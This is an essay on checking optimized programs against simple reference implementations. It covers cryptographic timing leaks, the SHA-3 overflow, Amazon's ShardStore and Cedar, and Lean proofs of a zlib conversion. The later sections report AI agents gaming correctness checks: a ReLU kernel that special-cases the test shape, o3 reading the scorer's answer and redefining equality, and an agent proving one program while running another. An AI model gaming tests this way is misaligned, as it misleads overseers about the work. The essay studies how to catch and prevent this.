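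Schwabe warned in his reply to Bernstein that a clever compiler could still turn the new lines back into a division, and that ordinary C compilers offer no systematic guarantee against this. Six months later, *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* (Purnal, 2024) reported a different leak in the same reference code. One function used bit operations to avoid branching on a secret bit, but recent versions of the compiler Clang sometimes produced a branch anyway. Purnal used the leak to recover a key on a laptop in about ten minutes. This leak was visible only in the compiled program, whereas a careful reader could have found the first by looking for slashes in the source code.

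### Checking for leaks separately

Differential testing would not have found either leak, because the old reference, the repaired one and the AVX2 version all return the same results. The tests that Go's assembly policy requires have the same limitation. Comparing outputs can also miss excessive memory use and stray reads.

Adding running times to the comparison wouldn't help, since the optimized version is supposed to take less time. What matters is whether the running time of a single program changes with the secret. Cryptographers can specify this separately. Let *T*(*p*, *s*) be the record of everything an attacker might learn from timing when the program runs on public input *p* and secret *s*: the branches it takes, the memory addresses it uses and the numbers it gives to instructions of variable duration. The requirement is then:

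for every *p* and all secrets *s* and *s*′, *T*(*p*, *s*) = *T*(*p*, *s*′).

This involves no reference. Bernstein and colleagues describe two ways to check it.

Bhargavan's group translated its Rust program into F*, a language for proving properties of programs, and labeled every number as secret or public. The F* library it used defines no division for secret numbers, so the type checker rejected the first faulty division. The checker missed the second kind at first because the group had labeled all ciphertexts public, as others had assumed they were. Once the group corrected the label, the checker rejected those divisions too. A reviewer would therefore have to read the labels. These checks apply only to source code, so they can't detect a leak that the compiler introduces.

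The other method examines the compiled program. Valgrind reports when a program uses uninitialized memory. Testers mark the secrets as uninitialized, and a modified Valgrind reports any division that uses them. It found all the faulty divisions in Kyber when gcc compiled it for small code size. In a larger trial on a 128-core machine, it checked 1,283 cryptographic programs in 87 minutes and reported divisions only in New Hope, an ancestor of Kyber. A wider search then flagged 556 lines of code in 139 programs, and nobody has worked out how many are exploitable. The method covers only the compiler settings the testers choose and the paths the program takes during the test.

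A reference could be simple again if separate tools checked the optimized code's output and timing. In the discussion of Purnal's report, Bernstein described doing this for small functions with a tool called saferewrite. His references are short and may leak, because they only need to show what each function computes. Saferewrite uses the solver Z3 to check that the compiled fast version gives the same output as the reference on every input, and a Valgrind-based tool checks the fast version's timing. He also favors writing critical code in assembly, which avoids the compiler, and thinks correctness proofs are easier for assembly than for C. Using separate checks is better than requiring one program to be both clear and safe, but it works only if nobody ships the reference. Kyber's reference was in so many products and libraries partly because it was official and easy to copy.

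### The SHA-3 buffer overflow

Programmers also copied a serious bug from the official code for SHA-3, which turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint. Mouha and Celi (2023), in *A Vulnerability in Implementations of SHA-3, SHAKE, EdDSA, and Other NIST-Approved Algorithms*, traced the bug to the version the designers submitted for the final round of NIST's competition in January 2011. The programming languages Python and PHP had both included the code.

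CIRCL's public vulnerability record, *CVE-2022-37454* (2022), calls the faulty program a "reference implementation", while Mouha's *CVE-2022-37454* calls it the "official" one. Other projects treated it as authoritative, but it is less clear whether the designers had submitted it as the reference that NIST's rules required or as their optimized version.

SHA-3 processes a message in blocks. For one variant, a block is 144 bytes. A program can supply the message in pieces, and the code has to work out how much of the next piece fits in the current block. Mouha (2024), in *How the SHA-3 Buffer Overflow Was Found using KLEE*, shows the faulty lines, which amount to this:

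```c
if (new_bytes + bytes_in_block > 144)
    new_bytes = 144 - bytes_in_block;
```

The sum has only 32 bits, so it can overflow. If a program supplies one byte and then 4,294,967,295 more, the sum should be 2³² but wraps around to 0. Since 0 is not greater than 144, the code starts copying more than four billion bytes into the block and writes far beyond its end. Python and PHP crashed on this input, and Mouha and Celi constructed a file that could run an attacker's code on the computer that hashed it. The fix compares the number of new bytes with the space left in the block, so there is no sum to overflow.

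The bug remained hidden for more than eleven years because triggering it takes a short piece of input followed by one of nearly four gigabytes. A NIST test that hashes a single enormous message exposed bugs in other libraries, but it doesn't supply the short piece first. Unlike the timing leaks, this bug can change the program's output or prevent it from returning at all. A comparison with an independently written SHA-3 would have revealed the bug if the input generator had tried such lengths. Mouha and Celi proposed a new test that includes them.

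Mouha found the bug with KLEE, a tool that treats a program's variables as unknowns and searches for values that break a stated rule, rather than by comparing two implementations. The rule was that supplying two pieces of a message separately must leave the same number of bytes waiting in the block as supplying them together. He left out the message's contents and tracked only the lengths. According to Mouha's slides, KLEE found the fault in the designers' code in one second. It took 20 seconds to prove that the repaired version obeys the rule, though for that proof he changed the block size to 128 bytes, which no variant of SHA-3 uses.

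## Small models of Amazon's systems and of zlib, checked by test and proof

A storage system keeps data between calls, as the SHA-3 code does, but much more of it. The right answer to a request depends on what users have stored, replaced and deleted before it, so a tester has to run the system and its reference through sequences of operations.

### An in-memory map as the reference for a disk store

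Amazon's S3 stores files for customers over the internet. It splits the files into pieces called shards and spreads them across many machines. A program called ShardStore manages the disks on each machine. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node in Amazon S3* (Bornholt et al., 2021) explains how Amazon tests ShardStore.

For its users, ShardStore does little more than store, retrieve and delete values by key. But it had over 40,000 lines of Rust at the time, because it has to do this quickly on disks that can lose power at any moment. It collects writes in memory before saving them, merges parts of its index in the background and moves data to free up space.

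The reference for the index is an ordinary in-memory hash table, which most programming languages provide. Merging and freeing space do nothing in the reference, since they should never change what a `get` returns. The reference models were about 1 percent as long as ShardStore.

The tests generate random sequences of operations, run them on both versions and compare the results. With ten possible operations at each step, there would be 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps, so the input generator favors inputs that are more likely to reveal mistakes. These include keys used in earlier steps, because a random key would almost never be in the store, and data sizes close to that of a disk page.

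Crashes need extra rules. ShardStore can accept a write before the data reaches the disk, so a crash may legitimately lose the latest writes, whereas a map never loses anything. The test therefore keeps track of which writes ShardStore has reported as saved, and applies two rules:

1. If ShardStore reported a write as saved before a crash, the value must be readable afterward, unless a later write replaced it.
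2. After a normal shutdown, ShardStore must report every write as saved.

Without the second rule, a program could satisfy the first by never reporting anything as saved. Here is a short sequence:

| Step | Map | Writes reported as saved |
|---|---|---|
| `put(A, red)` | A: red | none |
| `put(B, blue)` | A: red, B: blue | none |
| Save everything to disk | unchanged | red, blue |
| `put(A, green)` | A: green, B: blue | red, blue |
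| Crash and restart | A: red or green, B: blue | |

After the restart, `get(A)` may return red or green, but `get(B)` must return blue. If the third step had saved the index entry for B but left the value in memory, every `get(B)` before the crash would still have succeeded, and only the crash would have exposed the mistake.

When a test fails, the software removes steps and shrinks values as long as the test still fails. One failing sequence had 61 operations, including nine crashes. The shortened version had six operations and one crash, which is much easier for an engineer to follow.

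Bornholt and colleagues credit the whole effort with keeping 16 issues out of production. Some involved crashes, and others involved several threads working at once. For the latter, the team used additional tools that try different orders of execution. They also describe a bug that the comparison missed because it was in code that runs when data is not in the cache, and the cache in the tests was so large that this code never ran. A reviewer who relied on the map would have needed to know the test's settings to notice the gap.

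Specialists in formal methods wrote the first models in Rust and kept them beside the production code, so that ShardStore's other engineers could update them. Those engineers have since extended the checks to new features. They also use the models as simple substitutes for real components in other tests, which gives them another reason to keep the models up to date.

### Cedar's Lean model and Rust program

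Amazon went further with Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what, and proved that the reference itself has certain properties. A Cedar policy either permits or forbids something. The central decision is short:

```
if some forbid policy applies:        deny
else if some permit policy applies:   allow
else:                                 deny
```

Suppose one policy permits employees to read reports, and another forbids anyone from reading confidential reports. If an employee asks to read a confidential report, both policies apply and Cedar denies the request.

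The Cedar team wrote the reference in Lean and the production version in Rust. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the team can run the same definitions that it proves things about. It proved, among other things, that a forbid policy always overrides a permit policy and that Cedar allows nothing without a permit policy. Cedar's validator checks policies before anyone uses them and rejects those that could cause errors such as comparing a number with text. In a harder proof, the team showed that a policy the validator accepts can't cause that kind of error later.

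All these proofs are about the Lean model, which is roughly a tenth as long as the corresponding Rust. Differential testing connects the two. Pant (2026), who leads formal-verification teams at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reports in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* that Amazon runs about 100 million random comparisons every night and doesn't release a version until the results agree. Pant notes that this is not a proof. If a fault affected one random input in 4.3 billion, as Go's P-256 bug did, one night of independent random tests would have about a 2 percent chance of finding it. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take more than four months of nightly tests.

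*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) reports that the team found four bugs in the validator while working on the proofs and 21 other bugs through random testing. Some of those tests compared the Rust program with the Lean model, and others checked Rust code that had no model. Testing covered more code, so the totals don't show that it is the better method. Tests comparing the two versions would have missed any of the four validator bugs that both contained.

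The Cedar team could in principle replace the nightly comparison with a proof. Pant describes two tools for Rust. Verus checks statements that programmers write next to the code, and Aeneas translates Rust code into Lean. Microsoft uses Aeneas on SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library. According to 2026 slides from Lean's developers, Microsoft verifies the code as its engineers write it and adapts the proofs when the engineers add optimizations for particular processors.

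### De Moura's proposal

In February 2026, de Moura proposed having AI do most of this work. His essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* observes that "an inefficient program that is obviously correct can serve as its own specification". A person and an AI would write the simple program together. The AI would then write an efficient version and prove the two equivalent.

Lean's kernel, a program of a few thousand lines, checks every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system that found it. De Moura expects AI to reduce the work of writing such proofs enough to make them practical for ordinary software. He argues that a proof covers every input, whereas a program can be written to fit any fixed set of tests, and he gives a C compiler written by Claude as an example of such a program.

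A small part of a decompression program shows how an equivalence proof can cover inputs of any length. Compressed files use codes of different lengths, so the program has to read one bit at a time. The obvious reference treats the file as a list of bits and removes the first one at each read. A faster reader leaves the bytes where they are and keeps two numbers, *p* for the current byte and *o* for the position of the next bit within it, from 0 to 7:

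```
bit = (bytes[p] >> o) & 1
if o == 7:   p = p + 1;  o = 0
else:        o = o + 1
```

If the first byte is 10110110, both versions return 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, because this format starts with the rightmost bit. Proving that they always agree requires a statement connecting the list to the two numbers, which here is that the list contains exactly the file's bits from bit number 8*p* + *o* onward, and *o* is between 0 and 7. As in Reid's proofs about Arm's specification, the statement has to be true at the start and remain true after every step.

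At the start, *p* and *o* are 0 and the list is the whole file. If the statement is true before a read, both versions return the same bit. The list then gets one bit shorter, so 8*p* + *o* must grow by one for the statement to stay true. If *o* is less than 7, it does, because *o* grows by one and *p* stays the same. If *o* is 7, the new value is 8(*p* + 1) + 0, which is one more than 8*p* + 7. The versions therefore agree at every step, however long the file is.

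Suppose the programmer had written `o == 8` by mistake. After eight reads, *o* would be 8, which the statement doesn't allow, and the proof would fail there. (The program would also go wrong, because shifting an eight-bit number by eight places leaves 0.)

Someone with such a proof no longer needs to read the input generator or worry about a carry that occurs once in four billion cases. But they still have to read the reference, the conditions on the input and the exact statement of the theorem. They also have to trust the proof checker's kernel and whatever turns the proved program into one that runs.

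De Moura writes that when tests and code share a wrong assumption, testing won't reveal it, but a proof will. A proof can do this when the statement being proved is independent of the program, as with Cedar's validator. An equivalence proof alone can't reveal a mistake that both versions share, because they are still equivalent. It also doesn't cover timing leaks like Kyber's, for which de Moura calls for a separate proof.

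Agents can already prove equivalences for small systems. In his March 2026 slides *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, de Moura (2026) reports that ten agents designed a small programming language and proved 52 theorems about it in one weekend, without his touching the code. They proved that the language's interpreter can produce every result its definition allows, and no others. They also proved five compiler optimizations correct. The project took about 7,400 lines of Lean. However, the agents designed the language themselves, and production code is rarely as easy to reason about.

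Adam Langley, the cryptographer who had doubted that anyone could exploit the P-256 bug, tried the harder task of proving that assembly code matched functions written in Lean. He used Amazon's Lean model of 64-bit Arm processors, as he describes in ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). Such proofs would let language models optimize the assembly freely without introducing functional bugs. The approach worked for tiny functions, but Langley and several language models couldn't get it to scale. Even the bit-counting example that came with Amazon's model needed more memory than his computer had.

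Speed is one reason to want such proofs. Langley had also written a Lean program to decompress Zstandard, a newer compression format, and it took ten times as long as the standard tool.

### The zlib conversion

De Moura's main evidence was an experiment by Kim Morrison of the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean. Morrison had Claude convert zlib, a compression library written in C, to Lean. The essay describes four steps:

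| Step | Status in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Write a readable Lean version of zlib's compression format | done |
| Run zlib's existing tests on it | passed |
| State and prove its key properties | done |
| Write an optimized version and prove it equivalent to the readable one | ongoing |

The main theorem is about compressing data and then decompressing it. For every sequence of bytes *d* shorter than 2³⁰ bytes, or 1 GiB, and every compression level *v*:

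decompress(compress(*d*, *v*)) = *d*

This guarantee is useful, and no set of tests could establish it. But the theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller or to be in a format that other programs can read, so two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. For compatibility with the C library, the essay relies on the second step, which it says confirmed "behavioral equivalence". That claim is too strong, because the tests cover only selected inputs.

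There are two explanations for the 1 GiB limit. In his essay, De Moura says Claude needed a bound on the program's "fuel", a counter that falls as the program runs and guarantees that it eventually stops. He thought a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. *Why Lean?* (2026), a set of notes based partly on Claude's inspection of the code, calls it a guard against zip bombs, small files that expand to an enormous size. In the version of the theorem on the later slides from Lean's developers, the caller chooses a maximum output size, and the original data must not exceed it. This fits the second explanation better, at least for the later code.

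The essay also says that Claude worked with minimal human guidance. But De Moura told The Peterman Post that Morrison had written "a very complicated prompt", and according to *Why Lean?* a human expert decided what to prove and diagnosed the most difficult failures. Claude wrote most of the code and proofs. It needed four sessions to write the decompressor and 25 to prove it correct. There were about 660 sessions from February to April, and Pant puts the result at 32,000 lines of proof. The kernel checks those lines, so a reviewer doesn't have to read them, but somebody has to read the theorems.

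The project has completed parts of the fourth step. *Why Lean?* describes a proof that the project's fast bit reader always matches a list of bits. This proof is like the one above, but for the real code. The later slides present the conversion, the tests and the round-trip theorem, but no complete optimized version with a proof that it matches the readable one. The experiment therefore shows that an AI system can write a substantial program and prove an important property of it, but not yet that de Moura's full proposal works for a whole library.

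The post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break the Lean version. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then had it search for crashes and memory errors. In about 19 hours, Claude ran nearly 106 million tests and found no memory errors in the application code but two bugs elsewhere. One was in the ZIP archive reader, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file with a stated content size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory.

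The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program uses to manage memory. The proofs had assumed that this code worked. To allocate an array, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size. If the request is close to the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around, much as in the SHA-3 code, and the runtime reserves far too little memory.

The Lean proofs also don't help anyone who uses the C library. Version 1.4 of that library came out on November 4, 2026, according to zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*. zlib's developers list the errors they fixed, including one that could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer. It required a header with an invalid window size, then a call that reset or resynchronized the decompressor. Proving the round-trip theorem for the C code would not rule out such a bug, because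 the theorem covers only one call to compress followed by one to decompress. Finding the bug by comparing the code with a model would require testing sequences of calls, as for ShardStore.

Other researchers have proved properties of existing C code. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) covers parts of liblzma, a library for another compression format. Agents produced proofs for 22 theorems, while people kept control of the models and specifications. The theorems establish that the code is memory-safe and that any result it returns matches the model, provided that the stated conditions hold and the functions it calls behave as specified. The work also exposed a case of undefined behavior involving empty input. This approach lets people keep their existing fast program, but it took a lot of work, with agents using 1,595 sessions on a single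 component.

### Simpler algorithms in the Vero benchmark

A larger experiment tested how much agents can prove when they choose the program themselves. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) translated 43 software projects into Lean and added 2,705 statements about how the programs should behave. In one mode, the agent received a working program and had to prove the statements about it, while in the other it had to write the program as well. It had 90 minutes for each project.

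GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, proved every statement for 27 projects when it wrote the programs itself and for 25 when it was given them. Claude Opus 4.8 did so for eight and ten projects, respectively. Stronger models have come out since, so the comparison between writing the programs and being given them is more informative than the totals.

Choosing the program helped most clearly in a project that assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. Suppose one worker charges 4 for job A and 1 for job B, and another charges 2 and 3. The best assignment gives job B to the first worker and job A to the second, for a total of 1 + 2 = 3 instead of 4 + 3 = 7. The supplied 409-line program uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best assignment without trying them all. To prove that it works, an agent has to relate the program's internal bookkeeping to the lowest possible cost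 at every step. With this program, every agent proved the same 12 of the 19 statements and failed to prove any of those about finding the lowest cost.

When the agents could write their own program, three of the four wrote one that tries every assignment and keeps the cheapest. They proved all 19 statements. With 20 workers there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments, so the program is too slow for production, but it nearly restates the requirement.

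*Vero* calls the supplied program, the Hungarian algorithm, the reference implementation. A team that kept both programs would instead use the agents' slow program as the reference and the Hungarian algorithm as the optimized version. The agents had in effect written the simple program that de Moura's proposal starts with and proved it correct. None of them proved that the Hungarian algorithm finds the lowest cost, which is the harder part of the proposal.

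Ye, Lou and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler one. The agents proved all 250 statements in these cases, compared with 201 for the supplied programs. In the per-project results, 21 of the other 49 come from the assignment problem (seven for each of three agents) and 28 from a project on linked lists. In the fifth case, the agent proved all 84 statements with either program. Similarly, language models proved strong properties of one of the tables in Langley's decompressor in about 20 minutes, but they first had to rewrite the code that builds the table in a style that suits Lean's proof tools.

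Agents often did worse when they wrote the program themselves. Counting each agent's attempt at each project separately, agents completed 13 only when they wrote the program and 17 only when they received it. For a project on Huffman codes, which give common symbols shorter codes, Claude Opus 4.8 proved 116 of 127 statements about the supplied program but none about its own, because it had left three functions empty and the project didn't compile. Only GPT-5.5 at its highest setting completed more projects when it wrote the program than when it received it. For weaker agents, the extra programming used up time they needed for proofs.

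In another project, Opus wrote its own version of a small function that was already in the project's definitions. The two functions gave the same results, but Opus needed to prove this and couldn't, despite attempts in 16 of its scratch files. The proof would have been trivial if Opus had changed its function to match the existing one exactly. The agents generally settled on a program early and rarely went back to change it, even when a proof was stuck.

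Some of the statements were wrong even though people had reviewed them. While preparing the benchmark, Ye, Lou and colleagues let agents prove that a statement was false or impossible to satisfy, which led to corrections in 38 statements. In one pair, the first statement required a program to accept "=" as padding and the second required it to reject that character. Agents can find contradictions this way, but they can't find a consistent statement of the wrong requirement.

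During development, one agent also found a way to prove things about one program while running another. The task was to find the lowest-cost path through a network. The agent defined its function as whatever answer satisfies the specification, without saying how to compute it, so the proofs were trivial. It then used a Lean feature that substitutes different code when the program runs. The substitute, an ordinary path-finding algorithm, matched the supplied program's results on all 20,440 networks in a test. It may well have been correct, but no proof covered it. The benchmark now rejects programs that use this feature, and a reviewer who relies on a proof would have to check for it too.

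## Coding agents told to match an existing program

The *Vero* agent that proved theorems about one program while running another found a gap in the benchmark's check. Other agents have found gaps in checks that compare their code with an existing program. The best-documented cases involve GPU kernels, the short programs that do the heavy arithmetic of AI models on graphics processors. Writing fast kernels takes a lot of expertise, so researchers have tried having language models write them.

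### GPU kernels and a one-line reference

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, collected 250 tasks of this kind. Each one supplies a short program in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and asks for a faster equivalent. There are 100 single operations, such as multiplying two matrices, 100 sequences of several operations, and 50 complete neural networks. In one of the simplest tasks, the core of the reference is:

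```python
def forward(self, x):
    return torch.relu(x)
```

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Anyone who knows that can review the reference in a few seconds. The reference is only one line of code because it calls PyTorch, which often calls NVIDIA's optimized kernels, whose source code is not public. The reviewer is therefore trusting PyTorch as well as that line.

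Each task also includes a generator that produces random inputs of a fixed shape. The benchmark runs the reference and the new program on five of these inputs and requires the outputs to agree, apart from small rounding differences. It then measures how long each program takes.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether five inputs are enough by running 100 generated kernels on 100 inputs each. Fifty kernels matched the reference every time, 19 returned wrong values every time, and the other 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned an output of the wrong shape. No kernel was right on some inputs and wrong on others, which is reasonable evidence that five inputs are enough to catch ordinary mistakes. But all the inputs came from the same generators, so a kernel that fails only on inputs the generators never produce would still pass all 100 comparisons.

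*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel of this kind written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The inputs for the ReLU task were matrices with 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, and every entry was between 0 and 1, so ReLU left them unchanged. GPT-5.5's program returned any input of exactly this shape as it was, and ran a real ReLU kernel only for other shapes. It passed the comparison and appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch.

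Whether this program is wrong depends on which inputs count. It meets the requirement exactly if only the inputs that the generator can produce count. But nobody who read the reference would expect negative inputs to be excluded, since ReLU's purpose is to treat negative numbers differently. A reviewer would also have had to read the input generator to find out what the comparison had established.

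Some of the references were faulty. One ends by replacing every positive number with zero and then every negative number with zero, so its output is always zero. A program that returns zeros without computing anything matches it on every input. Zhang and colleagues excluded three such tasks, on which a program could appear 30 to 200 times faster than PyTorch without breaking any rule.

### Passing without doing the computation

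Other programs exploited the code that runs the comparison. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that it said could write kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch. (CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming its graphics processors.) Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's later admission that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

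An update to the benchmark, Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, describes one way a new program can pass the test without computing anything. The reference runs and leaves its answer in the graphics processor's memory. The new program then receives the same memory for its output and does nothing, so the test compares the reference's answer with itself.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported more elaborate examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a fast kernel for running totals. The program o3 wrote looked through the functions that had called it, found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed, and returned that. A graphics processor works in the background, so a timer has to wait for it to finish, and o3's program also turned off that wait. In another task, o3 changed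 the meaning of "equal" so that any comparison with its output came out true.

METR found such behavior in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one large collection of tasks. On a second collection, RE-Bench, it was more than 43 times as common, and on one task there it eventually occurred in every run. METR suggests the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because models could read the entire scoring function. o3 does not seem to have misunderstood the request. When METR showed it one of its own plans and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. These figures are for a 2025 model, and METR did not measure the rate in other models, but its impression was that o3 behaved this way substantially more often than earlier ones.

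The problem also affects programs other than kernels. GSO, a 2025 benchmark, has agents speed up real software projects and tests whether the changed code still works. In *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, GSO's developers report that up to 30 percent of a model's attempts gamed the benchmark in ways the correctness tests missed.

### Repairing the check

The Stanford lab recommends comparing a kernel's speed with the physical limits of the chip. A tester divides the amount of arithmetic by the chip's top calculating speed, and the amount of data by its top memory speed. A kernel that does all the required work cannot finish in less than the longer of these two times.

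Calculating the minimum possible run time would have exposed the ReLU shortcut. The matrix has about 1.6 billion entries of four bytes each, so a real kernel has to read 6.4 gigabytes and write another 6.4. On the H200 chip that Zhang and colleagues used, moving that much data takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A real kernel could therefore be 374 times faster than PyTorch only if PyTorch took at least a second. PyTorch took about 7 milliseconds on the ReLU task in *KernelBench v0.1*, even on an older chip.

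A second repair is to vary the inputs. *KernelBench v0.1* lets testers choose among several kinds of random numbers. Zhang and colleagues keep the original inputs and add three copies, multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negative copy catches the ReLU shortcut. They do not change the inputs' shape, because writing a kernel for one shape is a legitimate way to make it fast. Changing the shape would also have failed to catch the shortcut, since the program ran its genuine kernel on any other shape.

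The altered inputs also catch honest mistakes. One of GPT-5.5's kernels computes a variance by subtracting the square of the average from the average of the squares. The formula is algebraically correct, but it can lose most of its accuracy when those two numbers are nearly equal. The error was below 0.0001 on inputs between 0 and 1, but reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

Neither repair can detect a program that contains a new kernel but uses PyTorch instead of calling it, which the Stanford lab lists as a common trick. The output is correct on every input because PyTorch produced it, and the running time is plausible, so someone has to read the code. The lab warns that models keep finding new exploits after it fixes the known ones, and strongly recommends inspecting any program with a high score.

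Researchers have started to do some of this inspection with language models. After applying their new checks, Zhang and colleagues still had 453 kernels that ran faster than PyTorch. They gave the code to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, both of which had written some of the kernels. Six kernels were flagged as suspicious by both models, and a manual review found that four of these exploited the test inputs. Zhang and colleagues then asked for new kernels without showing the models the test inputs, and none of the four shortcuts still worked.

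*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) applied a similar review to Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 tasks, the reviewers started with the fastest kernel that had passed the correctness check. If it gamed the benchmark or only called PyTorch, they rejected it and tried the next fastest.

With the repairs in place, the reported speedups mostly disappeared. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models in May 2026, giving each five attempts per task and keeping the fastest correct one. These are the results for four of them:

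| Model | Tasks solved correctly | Average speed (PyTorch = 1) | Tasks on which it beat PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 0.88 | 53.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 0.80 | 51.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 0.60 | 42.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 0.47 | 40.9% |

Under the original rules, GPT-5.5's average had been 1.43. Most of the drop came from changing a PyTorch setting and had nothing to do with cheating. NVIDIA's chips have special circuits for multiplying matrices, but PyTorch uses them for 32-bit numbers only if the user turns on a setting. The original comparison left it off, so a new kernel could beat PyTorch just by using the circuits. On sequences of operations, turning the setting on reduced GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and altering the inputs then reduced it only to 0.85. The altered inputs mattered more for single operations, where shortcuts are easiest.

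Some of the speedups were real. PyTorch computes the common function GELU with seven separate kernels, each reading its input from memory and writing its result back. GPT-5.5 combined them into one kernel that reads and writes the data once, and this kernel was 8.5 times faster and passed on all four sets of inputs. GPT-5.5's kernels for sequences of operations were on average 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch's with a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses the special circuits by default.

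The models in this trial also could not run and revise their kernels, and stronger models have come out since, so the averages probably understate what agents can do now. Zhang and colleagues point out that allowing revision brings a new risk, because a model that learns which hidden inputs it failed on can adjust its kernel to those inputs without fixing the underlying mistake.

### A C compiler and a JavaScript engine

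Comparing whole programs is harder than comparing kernels because a failure gives much less information about where the mistake is. In February 2026 Anthropic used Claude agents working in parallel to build a C compiler, with the established compiler GCC as the trusted reference. According to de Moura's essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, the result was 100,000 lines long and was written in two weeks for under $20,000. That is more than 7,000 lines a day, far too many for one person to review carefully. The compiler can build a working Linux operating system, as well as the databases SQLite and PostgreSQL.

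Two correct compilers usually produce different machine code, so a tester has to compare what the compiled programs do when they run, not the files themselves. If a ten-line program gives a wrong result, the mistake is usually easy to find. Linux has thousands of source files, and if a compiler mistranslates one of them, the whole system may fail to start, which makes it hard to tell which file caused the failure.

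A trusted compiler helps to find that file, because code from two compilers can usually run together in one program. Suppose there are eight files and the new compiler mistranslates only file 6:

| Files for the new compiler | Files for GCC | Does the system start? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | none | no |
| 1 to 4 | 5 to 8 | yes |
| 5 and 6 | 1 to 4, 7 and 8 | no |
| 5 | all the others | yes |
| 6 | all the others | no |

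Each round rules out about half of the remaining files, so about 14 rounds are enough for 16,000 files. The search takes longer if two files cause a failure only in combination. At the end, an engineer or agent has one file to examine and a correct translation to compare it with.

GCC can be the test oracle for a new compiler, and people trust it because they have used it for decades. But it is a large optimizing compiler that few people have read, not a reference implementation written for readers, so it doesn't give a reviewer anything shorter to read.

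De Moura claims that Claude's compiler "hard-codes values to satisfy the test suite" and "will not generalize", but he doesn't give an example. For the ReLU kernel, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues could point to the line that checks for the test's exact shape. The claim that the compiler will not generalize also fits poorly with de Moura's own report that it can build Linux and two databases that run. To do that, a compiler has to translate a huge variety of C code correctly, which it can't do by storing a few expected answers.

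However, if the agents kept revising the compiler until these programs worked, the programs were part of its test suite too, and success with them is weaker evidence about others. A compiler could also handle most C code and still contain some hard-coded values. Someone could settle this by searching the source code for such values and running both compilers on programs the agents had never seen. De Moura thinks tests with generated inputs would probably catch this kind of cheating. The generator would have to avoid programs whose meaning the C standard leaves undefined, because two correct compilers may treat those differently. Without such evidence, the claim about hard-coded values is unproven, and the claim that the compiler won't generalize looks too strong.

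When the developers of the web browser Ladybird ported their JavaScript engine to Rust with help from AI, they required the new version's output to be identical to the old version's. This rule suits a translation because the old program already settles every choice that a specification might leave open. Reviewers also don't have to judge which differences are acceptable.

Identical output can also help locate mistakes if an engine works in stages. A typical engine first turns a program's text into a tree, then turns the tree into simple instructions. For `1 + 2 * 3`, the tree has to show that the multiplication comes first. If the two versions build the same tree but produce different instructions, the mistake is in the second stage.

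Under such a rule, the port has to reproduce the old engine's bugs, and developers have to correct them separately. Matching output also doesn't show whether the new code is well organized, so the people who will maintain the port still have to read it, even if they can leave most of the checking for wrong results to the comparison.

*Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (Jain, 2026) describes a way to locate mistakes in even smaller pieces. Jain's system, Syzygy, used language models to translate Zopfli, Google's 3,000-line C compression library, into Rust. It ran the complete C program, used those runs to create tests for individual functions, and checked each translated function as it went. The finished Rust version matched the original on a million inputs, which is still too few to rule out a bug as rare as the one in Go's P-256 code.

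### Microsoft's table experiment

An agent can also match the reference in every test without delivering the program the user asked for. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied this at Microsoft in *Building to the Test*. They gave agents an interactive table from the company's Fluent UI collection, written in React, and asked them to recreate it in Angular, another framework for building web pages. The table, which appears in products such as Teams, lets users sort and select rows and resize columns. The original has about 5,800 lines.

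The React version was the specification. The agents could read and run it, and under their instructions it was correct wherever the written description was ambiguous. The instructions also required the result to be a library of "standalone, reusable building blocks", not "monolithic demos", so that other programmers could use the parts in their own pages.

Ma and colleagues compared the two versions with 222 tests that operate a web browser automatically. One test clicks the same column heading three times and checks that the rows are in ascending order again. The React table passes all 222. A browser can't display a library on its own, so the agents also had to build a demonstration page that uses the library for the tests to run on.

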